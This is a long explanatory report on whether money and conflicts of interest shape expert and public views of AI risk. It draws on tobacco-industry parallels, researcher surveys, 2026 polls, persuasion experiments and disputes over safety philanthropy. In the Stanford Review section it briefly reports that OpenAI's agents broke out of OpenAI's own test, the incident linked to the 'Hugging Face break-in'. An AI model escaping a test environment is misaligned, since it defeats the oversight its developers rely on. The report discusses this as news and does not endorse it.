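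Tobacco companies also set up a research council, which by 1986 claimed more than $130 million in grants and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they turned down any proposal that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or that nicotine was addictive. The funded research included work on whether keeping pet birds causes lung cancer. According to the European Environment Agency, the industry's main motive was to generate controversy about the risks.

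*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* covers 106 articles that summarized other people's research. Of these, 39 concluded that passive smoking was harmless, and authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 29 of the 39. After allowing for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, only tobacco ties predicted this conclusion. The odds of reaching it were about 88 times higher for authors with ties than for those without, with a very wide margin of error (16 to 477). Companies' choice of what to test can't easily explain this gap, because both groups were summarizing much the same published research.

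Tobacco companies wanted a real danger to look doubtful. The closest parallel in AI is a company that plays down risk to avoid regulation. The usual complaint about safety organizations is instead that their donors pay for alarming claims. Critics who compare those donors with tobacco companies therefore need separate evidence that funders can exaggerate a danger as effectively as tobacco companies hid one.

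### Changed minds or chosen people

Tobacco money could have changed what those authors concluded, or the companies could have picked authors who already doubted the danger. Either would produce the same gap in conclusions between people with industry ties and people without them.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls the second process "industrial selection". From a varied group of scientists, a company funds those whose views and methods suit it, and does not interfere with their work. The grants help them publish and the publications help them win promotion, so after some years more senior people hold the company's preferred view, although nobody has changed their mind. Tobacco lawyers did this deliberately by seeking out sympathetic academics.

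Money can also influence research without anyone lying. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta used a lenient test for ruling out chance when it published internal research on its platform's benefits for well-being, while collaborations that studied possible harms around the 2020 American election used a much stricter one. The collaborations measured a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform and reported it as not significant, though it would easily have passed the lenient test. The stricter test is good practice in a study that measures many outcomes, so the difference doesn't prove a cover-up. But a company that could choose between two defensible tests would have a reason to prefer the one that made its product look better.

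If funding changes what people conclude, each funded person's opinion should count for less. If funders only select people who already agree with them, that is no reason to discount any one person's opinion, but agreement among many funded people is less informative, because a donor could find ten worried researchers whatever the facts were.

Telling the processes apart requires a record of people's views from before they received funding. Suppose researchers at AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 5% on average, and those at universities put it at 10%. If the company researchers already said 5% before they were hired, the gap comes from selection. If they used to say 10%, and those who stayed at universities haven't moved, something about the job changed their minds.

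Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, suggest comparing what researchers in natural language processing publish before and after they join a company. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* reports a similar comparison for AI researchers, whose work tended to become less novel and less influential after they moved to companies. This comparison doesn't measure their views on risk. Young, highly cited researchers are also the most likely to move, so some of the decline might have happened anyway after an unusually good start.

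A new job also changes what a person knows. Someone who joins a frontier lab sees unreleased models, and she may revise her risk estimate because of them rather than her salary. Grants would allow a cleaner test. A foundation could ask every applicant for a risk estimate, then ask again a few years later and compare the applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

### How worried people are, by job

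The available comparison for AI risk is a survey taken at a single point in time. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed the survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. He asked how much they agreed with various statements, but not how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

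| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
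| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The published percentages and averages imply that only about 14 people from industry and seven or eight safety researchers answered these questions. Chance could easily explain the difference between industry and academics on whether the risks are overstated, but it probably doesn't explain the 1.7-point gap between academics and safety researchers.

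Industry respondents were the least confident that existing methods lead to AGI, the opposite of what we would expect if companies had taught their staff to exaggerate AI's powers. They were also the least likely to call safety work a waste of time, which doesn't fit the idea that commercial interest makes people hostile to it. However, "industry" here covers engineers at any company, including people who build shopping recommendation systems and have no obvious stake in a debate about extinction.

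Safety researchers' salaries may have little to do with their concern, because a person who already expects a catastrophe has a good reason to go into safety research. Most of the safety researchers surveyed had taken part in the same program, the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded the survey.

Field suggests an explanation that doesn't involve money, which is that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. People who knew less about ideas from that research tended to be less worried, but worried people also have more reason to read it. His survey included a weak test, in which he randomly assigned participants to read a short passage that either argued that advanced technology was dangerous or reported ordinary AI news. The passages barely changed anyone's views, but people learn little from a few minutes of reading.

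Selection can produce very large gaps in opinion even when nobody is paid for their views. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University, before the event started, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 50.5% on average. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their average was 16.2% and their median was 5%. The question's wording and answer format differed, and AI advanced a good deal between the two surveys, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend.

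### Which came first, the worry or the money

People worried about losing control of AI decades before large philanthropic grants for AI safety began, around the time OpenAI was founded in late 2015. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to say how to keep it under control. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay on the dangers of new technologies that Field used as one of his passages. By 2004 a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, was publishing work on what goals an advanced AI should have.

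So funding didn't create the worry, but critics can accept this and still argue that it determined which worries grew. In 2015 a donor could have funded research on mass unemployment, surveillance or extinction, and a decade of grants would have given the chosen subject institutes, graduates and senior figures. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was unethical corporations using AI, and people with that view might now be more prominent if donors had preferred it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe this selection process, which works equally well on old, sincere beliefs and new ones.

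The 2023 survey is a better answer to the critics than the early history, because it went to AI researchers in general, few of whom can have depended on safety grants. The median estimate of 5% is far below what the Harvard audience said, but it is high for the probability of human extinction or something close to it. The survey doesn't settle the matter, because worried researchers may have been more willing to respond, and some may have become worried through a debate that grants had amplified. Records of the same people's views from before 2015 would help, including the views of those who never received a grant.

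### Company money in university AI research

Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could classify 149 of the 267 professors, and 77 of those (52%) had received a grant or award directly from a large technology company. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had. Counting past jobs and student funding as well, 32 of the 33 had financial ties to such companies.

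The share with direct funding was also 58% among all the professors who worked on AI (48 of 83), so companies don't seem to have singled out the ethicists. The data come from four elite universities, and the 118 professors whose funding is unknown could change these figures. Abdalla and Abdalla also didn't test whether the money altered anyone's conclusions, and they say they can't prove that companies intended it to. They note that Google once questioned research critical of it because Oracle, another technology company, had funded the group that did the research.

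Companies are taking the lead in basic AI research that universities used to do, according to MIT Sloan's summary of an article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Almost 70% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing and found that 28% had an author from a company. In 2024, more than a third did. The main professional body in that field did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

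Such ties could make experts play down risk. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that an industry facing regulation has an interest in denying risks and delaying action. It gives the example of an article on evidence-based AI policy that did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the five would have written anything different without those affiliations.

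Funding may affect what people study rather than what they conclude. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), half of the social media research in top journals has industry ties that authors could have disclosed, but most authors didn't disclose them. Researchers with ties were less likely to focus on the effects of the platforms' large-scale features. If AI research follows the same pattern, too few people could be looking for the most serious dangers, even if every published finding is sound.

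If many of the academics in Field's survey had industry grants or past industry jobs, company money could have affected both them and the industry staff, so a small gap between the two groups would not mean that money has no effect. It would be better to compare academics with and without company ties, but Abdalla and Abdalla found only one professor without ties among the 33 AI ethics researchers whose ties they could determine.

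### Newspaper endorsements

Claims from people with an interest in the outcome deserve some extra skepticism, at least in medicine, and there is evidence that people apply it outside the laboratory. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, studied how newspapers' endorsements of presidential candidates affected readers. They expected an endorsement to carry more weight when it went against the paper's usual leaning, as a warning does when the adviser is reluctant to give it.

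In their 2008 working paper, Knight and Chiang used daily polls from the 2000 and 2004 elections, with 32,014 people who had said which newspaper they read most. They used each newspaper's owner and its readers' politics to estimate how likely it was to endorse the Democrat. They then compared readers polled before the endorsement with readers of the same newspaper polled afterwards.

In 2000 the *New York Times*, which had an estimated 90% chance of endorsing Al Gore, endorsed him. The *Dallas Morning News* had a 17% chance of endorsing Gore and endorsed George W. Bush. Each persuaded less than 1% of its readers to switch. The *Denver Post* endorsed Gore despite having a 35% chance of doing so, and the *Chicago Sun-Times* endorsed Bush despite a 58% chance of endorsing Gore. According to Brown University, where the researcher Knight worked, these two unexpected endorsements each persuaded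 about 3% of the paper's readers.

Knight and Chiang estimated these percentages with a statistical model because nobody counted the readers who switched. When they treated all endorsements as equally credible, they found no clear effect, which suggests that predictable endorsements have very little effect. They also considered whether the *New York Times* endorsement failed to sway readers only because most of them already supported Gore. The pattern was stronger among readers who called themselves moderate, which counts against that explanation.

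In other checks, the result was weaker when each newspaper's readers were allowed to follow their own trend during the campaign. It was no longer statistically significant when each paper's leaning was estimated from everyone in its area rather than from its own readers. The 2000 election alone also gave no significant result, although the most striking examples come from it.

The study involves political leaning rather than money, and regular readers have had years to learn which way their newspaper leans. Most people don't know an AI company or a nonprofit that well, so they may discount its warnings too much or too little. The nearest equivalent to the *Denver Post* endorsement would be an AI warning from someone well known for dismissing such warnings. If the effect were the same size, only about 3 in 100 listeners would change their minds.

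## Surveys: whom the public trusts about AI and what it believes

In the autumn of 2026, pollsters asked Americans what they thought of the people who run AI companies, and how much they feared AI.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on September 30, found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"). Only 3% had a lot. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

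Other polls from those weeks had similar results. In a four-day Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 people between September 16 and 18. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that respondents tended to doubt that companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves. In an AP-NORC poll published on October 8, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) adds that people had little confidence in either political party to manage it.

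Some of the distrusted leaders have warned of catastrophe. The polls can't show that this distrust hardly matters, even though people share the leaders' fear.

### Trusted to do what?

Quinnipiac's question didn't specify what people would be trusting the leaders to do. Other pollsters' questions did, but they mostly asked about conduct rather than honesty. Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters don't trust AI leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. Reuters/Ipsos asked about companies' ability to regulate themselves.

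People can believe a chief executive's warning about a danger and still not trust him to manage it. The warning can even lower that trust, because if he says his product might kill everyone, people have a good reason not to leave him in charge of it.

The questions also differ too much for anyone to rank speakers by public trust. Quinnipiac asked about company leaders, AP-NORC about political parties and Gallup about businesses. Ranking scientists, executives, nonprofits and officials would require one question that covered all of them, preferably about whether they tell the truth about AI's dangers.

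### Two towns with the same totals

Quinnipiac's figures of 74% and 73% add up to 147%, so at least 47% of Americans must both distrust AI leaders and worry about human survival. But the figures don't show whether distrustful people worry more or less than trusting ones.

Survey totals for distrust of AI leaders and fear of AI don't show how the two are related. Suppose that in each of two towns with 100 residents, 75 people distrust AI leaders and 75 fear AI. In the first town, all 25 people who trust the leaders are afraid, and so are 50 of the 75 who don't. Fear is less common among the distrustful residents, as it would be if they discounted the leaders' warnings. In the second town, all 75 distrustful residents are afraid and none of the trusting ones are.

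With separate figures for trusting and distrustful people, we could tell the towns apart, but not which attitude came first. People who think AI might kill them are unlikely to think well of the people who build it, so fear could cause distrust. If so, the second town could exist even if everyone in it gave executives' warnings little weight.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) provides weak evidence that people's fear of AI doesn't depend on trusting companies. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of Americans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%, while the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% and the share who saw more harm than good rose from 36% to 47%. If fear depended on trust, it should have fallen too. However, Gallup asked about businesses in general, including those such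 as banks that use chatbots, and the overall four-point fall in trust is small.

### Fear that came before the warnings

People may also have been reacting to events. By the time of the September polls, they could have read about the Hugging Face break-in, which could alarm even people who didn't trust AI executives. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had also followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

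Yet general attitudes to AI hardly changed during those months. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March, before the break-in and the autumn warnings. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be due to chance.

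The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20 and found that 42% expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next decade, while only 17% expected a positive effect. Distrust of technology executives was already widespread in August 2023, when 82% of voters in one poll did not trust them to regulate themselves. That poll appears in a list compiled by the advocacy group Public Citizen.

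So someone who distrusted AI leaders and feared AI in September 2026 may have done both for years. In that case, the leaders' warnings that autumn did not create the fear, and its persistence doesn't show how much people discounted the warnings. To measure the warnings' effect, pollsters would have needed to question the same people shortly before and after they heard them.

### Warnings that arrive by another route

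Respondents who ignore executives' warnings about AI may still believe someone else's. By September, AI researchers had quit their jobs over their fears, and politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon were calling for federal action. A person who got the idea of catastrophe from any of them could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they distrusted AI leaders and feared AI.

Listeners may also not realize that a warning originally came from a company. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on a Politico poll in six countries, recounts a speech by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. She joined the calls for a pause and argued that if the people developing the technology were clear about it, Europe should be too. Europeans who trust her may give the warning she took from developers more credit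 than if they had heard it directly from a company, much as the Yale students came to accept articles once they stopped connecting them with *Pravda*.

More than half of adults in each of the six countries saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. About half in each country favored a pause in AI development, from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom. These figures don't show how much people learned from politicians, from companies and from reports of incidents.

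### Do people think the warnings are a stunt?

Politico's American poll came closer to asking whether people thought the warnings were sincere. The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for the poll between September 13 and 15 (Blaze Media, *Poll*, 2026). Landymore (*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026) reports that only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt. He calls the skeptics a loud minority and concludes that the public is mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying".

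The 26% is the best single figure on suspicion of these warnings, but it doesn't mean that the other 74% thought the warnings were sincere. Some may have been unsure. In the same poll, 22% had no answer when asked whether to pause AI development. People could also suspect motives other than marketing. They might not call the warnings a marketing stunt if they thought executives wanted rules that would hurt their competitors, or if they thought executives were sincere but had spent too long among worried colleagues.

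People can fear AI without thinking the warnings about it are honest. In the Politico poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, for a total of 63%. Some of them may also be among the 26% who suspected the executives' warnings were a stunt. The two views are consistent if their fear is based on something other than the executives' word.

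### Elon Musk's warnings

Most polls ask about AI leaders as a group, but Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) tested reactions to a warning from a named person. Between March 23 and April 3, 1,087 adults answered open-ended questions aloud, and Slingshot transcribed and sorted their replies. One question quoted Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, as calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization" and more dangerous than nuclear warheads. It then asked whether people trusted him to manage the risks.

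Slingshot reports that many respondents took the warnings seriously, but a majority did not trust Musk to manage the danger. A significant minority thought his intelligence and record made him better suited to do so than most people. Several respondents said, unprompted, that it was contradictory to warn about AI while building it.

This is better evidence than the Quinnipiac pairing that people can separate a warning from the person who gives it, because respondents were reacting to Musk's words. But Slingshot's summary gives no percentages for the question, which asked about managing the risk, not whether the warning was true. No comparison group heard the same words from someone else. Respondents also had strong feelings about Musk before anyone mentioned extinction. In a separate question about his ownership of Grok, their answers had more to do with what they already thought of him than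 with the product.

In the same survey, Slingshot told respondents that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and that the Department of War had then blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. Respondents across party lines praised the refusal, and some thought the blacklisting vindicated Anthropic. The augmentation principle predicts this reaction to a company that is penalized for its position, although people can praise a company's conduct without believing its forecasts.

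Slingshot told respondents in the question what Anthropic had lost. When it asked about AI companies more generally, most respondents had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. A sacrifice can't make a company more credible to people who have never heard of the sacrifice or who credit it to the wrong company.

### How the question changes the answer

A poll's wording can change how widespread the fear of extinction appears to be. Besides the Quinnipiac and Politico polls, three others asked about it within about a year. Android Central reported on one by Yahoo and YouGov. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters, and *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH) covers one by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

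| Poll | When | Answer | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Politico/Public First | September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | Blaze Media |
| Yahoo/YouGov | Autumn 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% | Android Central |
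| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
| The Argument | May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain |

These answers may be consistent, since a person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could be very concerned about it without calling it likely. The polls also covered different groups at different times. But critics can quote the 73% to argue that the public has accepted the warnings, or the 27% to argue that it hasn't.

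Few people seem to treat their fear of AI as a political priority. In the survey Jain discusses, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but left AI off their list. The survey took place before the Hugging Face break-in, so the share naming AI may be higher now. Some voters may also think that no politician can do anything about the risk. Still, when someone says that AI will probably kill everyone but ranks other issues higher, it's hard to know what the first answer means. A speaker's financial interest might have little effect on how people answer a pollster but a larger effect on whether they act.

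Many respondents also know little about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a safety organization, reported that just under half of Americans could accurately assess whether AI can deceive people. Readers who distrust the institute's warnings could distrust its survey too, but they can check a poll for bias more easily than a speech by looking at the exact questions and who answered them.

### Conservatives trust business more and fear AI less

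Political loyalty may affect belief in AI warnings more than the speakers' finances do. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, although both groups had lived through the same incidents and could hear the same executives.

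In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. Distrust of companies doesn't explain this gap. Republicans trust businesses to use AI responsibly more than any other political group does, at 35% in Gallup's 2026 survey against 27% of all Americans. If belief in the warnings depended mainly on trust in companies, Republicans should have been the most worried.

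Another possible reason is that President Trump has called the warnings a hoax. His supporters may have believed him over the executives. But he may also have been repeating what many of his supporters already thought, and the polls can't distinguish the two. The parties are closer on some questions. In the Politico poll, 17% of Trump voters and 17% of Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

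### A scientist or a journalist

Experiments can separate the effect of the speaker from the effect of the message because researchers assign both. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) recruited 2,142 Americans and gave most of them a short text about either how AI could save energy or how much electricity it uses. The researchers credited each version to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing.

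Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from -100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group's average was 8.5, and the table shows how far each text moved the average from that baseline.

| Text | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a lot of energy | -28.4 | -30.4 |

The text's claims had a large effect, but its source had almost none. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the source affected only one of them, whether people wanted a fridge with AI in it. With so many comparisons, this result could easily be chance. They also cite an experiment by Hafner and colleagues (2019), who tried four kinds of messenger for advice about home heating and likewise found an effect of the message but not of the messenger.

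People may still care who warns them about AI, because the experiment compared two fairly respectable sources. Neither the scientist nor the journalist had an obvious stake in the claim, and the news outlet was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions ultimately relied on scientists. ChatGPT became clearly less persuasive when DiGiuseppe and Robison gave people a reason to suspect it of bias.

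The study also found that people who read about AI's electricity use became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by about 10 points on the same kind of scale, although the text was only about the environment. People seem to form one broad opinion of AI and adjust it when they hear bad news of any kind. Some of the fear of extinction that pollsters record may therefore come from stories about power bills or lost jobs rather than from warnings about extinction.

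### The missing comparison

Neither Brodeur and colleagues nor DiGiuseppe and Robison varied the employer or funder of a person warning of an AI catastrophe. Any estimate of how much credibility such a person loses by having a financial stake must therefore be extrapolated from experiments on drug trials, election advertising, climate advice and chatbots. Those experiments are a fairly safe guide to the direction of the effect but not to its size, because AI executives are famous, their interests could favor either exaggerating or playing down the danger, and the danger they describe has no precedent.

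A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could show participants the same warning but attribute it to a lab's chief executive, an employee who had resigned, a university professor or a researcher at a nonprofit. Some participants would also read that the nonprofit's main donor held shares in an AI company. Another group would read the warning with no name attached, to show whether distrusted speakers make it less believable or trusted speakers make it more so. A control group would read no warning. The researchers would ask separately whether the speaker was honest, whether the speaker was well informed and how likely a catastrophe was. They would also need to ask what participants thought the speaker stood to gain, since people may disagree about that.

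Such an experiment would have to be large. If 60% of people believed the professor and 55% believed the executive, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Seven groups would require more than 10,000 participants. A study with 200 people in each group could easily miss a difference of that size, and researchers might then report that money makes no difference.

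## Disputes over the philanthropic funding of AI safety organizations

Critics who say that money is behind warnings about AI often mean philanthropy, and a few donors do fund most of the nonprofit work on AI risk. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for this work) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

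The grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new research organization, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The foundation has also sped up its decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and a $10 million grant for an institute of mathematicians took 12 days from the first conversation. Moving quickly makes sense if dangerous AI may arrive soon, but this process leaves very few people deciding where much of the field's money goes.

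Most of that money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that over $200 million of that total, roughly a fifth, came from other donors. Coefficient told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors over several years for global health and wellbeing, so the couple's share of the AI money may be higher still.

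The next best-known funders are much smaller. Jaan Tallinn finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which plans to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, received cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site whose figures are worth checking. Many organizations receive money from several of these funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences (Eric Schmidt's foundation) among the main supporters of FAR.AI, a research group.

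### Donors who own AI shares

Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million and valued the company at about $461 million, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. Moskovitz also invested. At its listing price, Anthropic was worth more than 3,000 times its 2021 valuation. Early investors' stakes have grown less in value than the company has because it has since issued new shares. Reports still put Tallinn's possible gain in the tens of billions of dollars, though the exact size of his stake is not publicly known.

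In 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake, worth $500 million according to Longterm Wiki, into a nonprofit vehicle. If the figure is right and the vehicle has kept the shares, they are now worth several times that. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He also sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 (Fortune, 2025).

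Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that this lets him give more when AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most needed. The policy is a sensible hedge, but it also means that the field would have the least money after a crash in AI shares, even if the technology were still dangerous.

Future donations depend even more on share prices. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a public benefit fund, according to the Associated Press. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the combined value of the company's fund, its matching of employees' gifts and its founders' pledge depends on the share price. The title describes the terms of the founders' pledge.

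IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports that the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and at $82.79 on November 25. The drop cut the value of the founders' pledge by about $19 billion within days, nearly 20 times what Coefficient gave to all causes in 2025. Safety organizations have already seen one donor's fortune vanish, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. Those that had counted on its founder's Future Fund lost promised grants or had to return money.

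### One donor, many voices

Sources that share a funder are not independent, so their agreement should count for less than it appears to. For example, a congressional aide might read a newspaper story about a dangerous AI model, written by a reporter on a fellowship, that quotes a researcher at Redwood Research and includes a chart from Epoch AI. A policy fellow in the aide's office might then say that the story is right. The aide would seem to have heard from four separate sources, but Coefficient could have helped to pay for all of them.

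The critics' best argument doesn't require anyone to lie. Politico made part of it in October 2023, when it reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. The foundation openly hopes to supply government with expertise. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that the kinds of people it supports could later be hired by regulators (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026).

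The fellowship in the example could come from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Coefficient helps to fund. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a fiercely partisan article, reports that Tarbell pays an average of more than $7,600 per story it supports, and up to $20,000 for some. Tarbell also pays the salaries of reporters who work for up to two years at outlets such as Bloomberg, NBC News and *The Guardian*. Tarbell says that donors have no say in the journalism, that independent judges score the applications and that its staff never see a story before publication.

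The Dossier replies that an organization has no need to edit reporters' copy if it can choose which reporters to fund. A panel that prefers pitches about dangerous capabilities will get more stories about them, so readers will see more of that subject than they otherwise would, even if every story is accurate. But The Dossier shows only how Tarbell could tilt coverage, not how far it has, because it doesn't compare the funded stories with the rejected pitches or with what the same newsrooms published before the grants.

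In November 2025 David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, used the slogan "Doomer Industrial Complex" and, according to Fortune (2025), argued that public distrust of AI was manufactured rather than organic. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology and media researcher. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. She estimated their spending on AI risk at more than $1 billion.

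Weiss-Blatt's map supports the claim that a few people pay for much of this work. It doesn't support Sacks's claim that their money made the public distrust AI, because a list of grants can't show what effect the grants had. To support that claim, he would need evidence that public opinion changed in the places where the money was spent and stayed the same elsewhere.

The opposite complaint is that the donors are too gentle with the industry. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt AI development, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient says it is preparing for a wave of new donations, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives. Coefficient has some reason to avoid Anthropic's harshest critics if it hopes to advise the company's newly rich employees.

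The refusal may have had other reasons. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit in the same community, claims that since about 2023 Open Philanthropy has favored grants that obviously pose little risk to its reputation. A cautious foundation might turn down a protest group without considering Anthropic. Either motive would leave the field less varied than if many donors chose separately, so Sacks and Elmore could both be partly right. The donors may have increased the number of people who warn about AI while favoring warnings that companies can tolerate.

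### The Stanford Review's investigation

After the Hugging Face break-in, critics began to say that the donors' network had also planned the political response. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged a premeditated effort by effective altruists to win support for a government slowdown of AI. Its account starts with two bills in Congress that followed within days of the disclosure. An open letter from 1,300 lab employees and the 91-page independent investigation of the incident came next, and Anthropic's chief executive then published an essay calling for the labs to slow down. The newspaper traces many of the people involved to the same donors, employers and online forum.

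Most of the alleged ties are real, and some matter. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the employees' letter organizational support, and Encode's backers include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. These ties are relevant to anyone who took the letter for a purely spontaneous protest.

But much of the evidence would look the same if nobody had planned a campaign. The newspaper reports that several researchers have had accounts on an effective altruism forum for a decade or more, and who once dated whom. People who took up AI safety ten years ago often came through effective altruism, so such ties are to be expected. They are weak evidence of a campaign, but they fit a suspicion of knowledge bias, since people who share friends and reading may share blind spots.

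The strongest sign of planning is that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview about a researcher's resignation from Anthropic 18 minutes before he announced it himself. Someone clearly arranged this in advance, as people with news to announce often do, but that falls far short of showing that anyone coordinated the crisis. The crisis began when OpenAI's agents broke out of OpenAI's own test, which no donor could have scheduled. Advocates were probably ready to use an incident when one came, and the newspaper concedes that their recommendations might reduce the risk.

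### What the billions count

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map with a total of $2.9 billion. That total is one of several figures in circulation that count different things.

| Total | Who uses it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $883 million | Weiss-Blatt, in an early summary | Grants in public data |
| $1.5 billion | Weiss-Blatt, soon afterwards | The same, plus the 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute |
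| $2.9 billion | Weiss-Blatt, October 2026 | Past grants and projected commitments |
| $5.9 billion | Bull Moose Project | Money the donor network has already spent |
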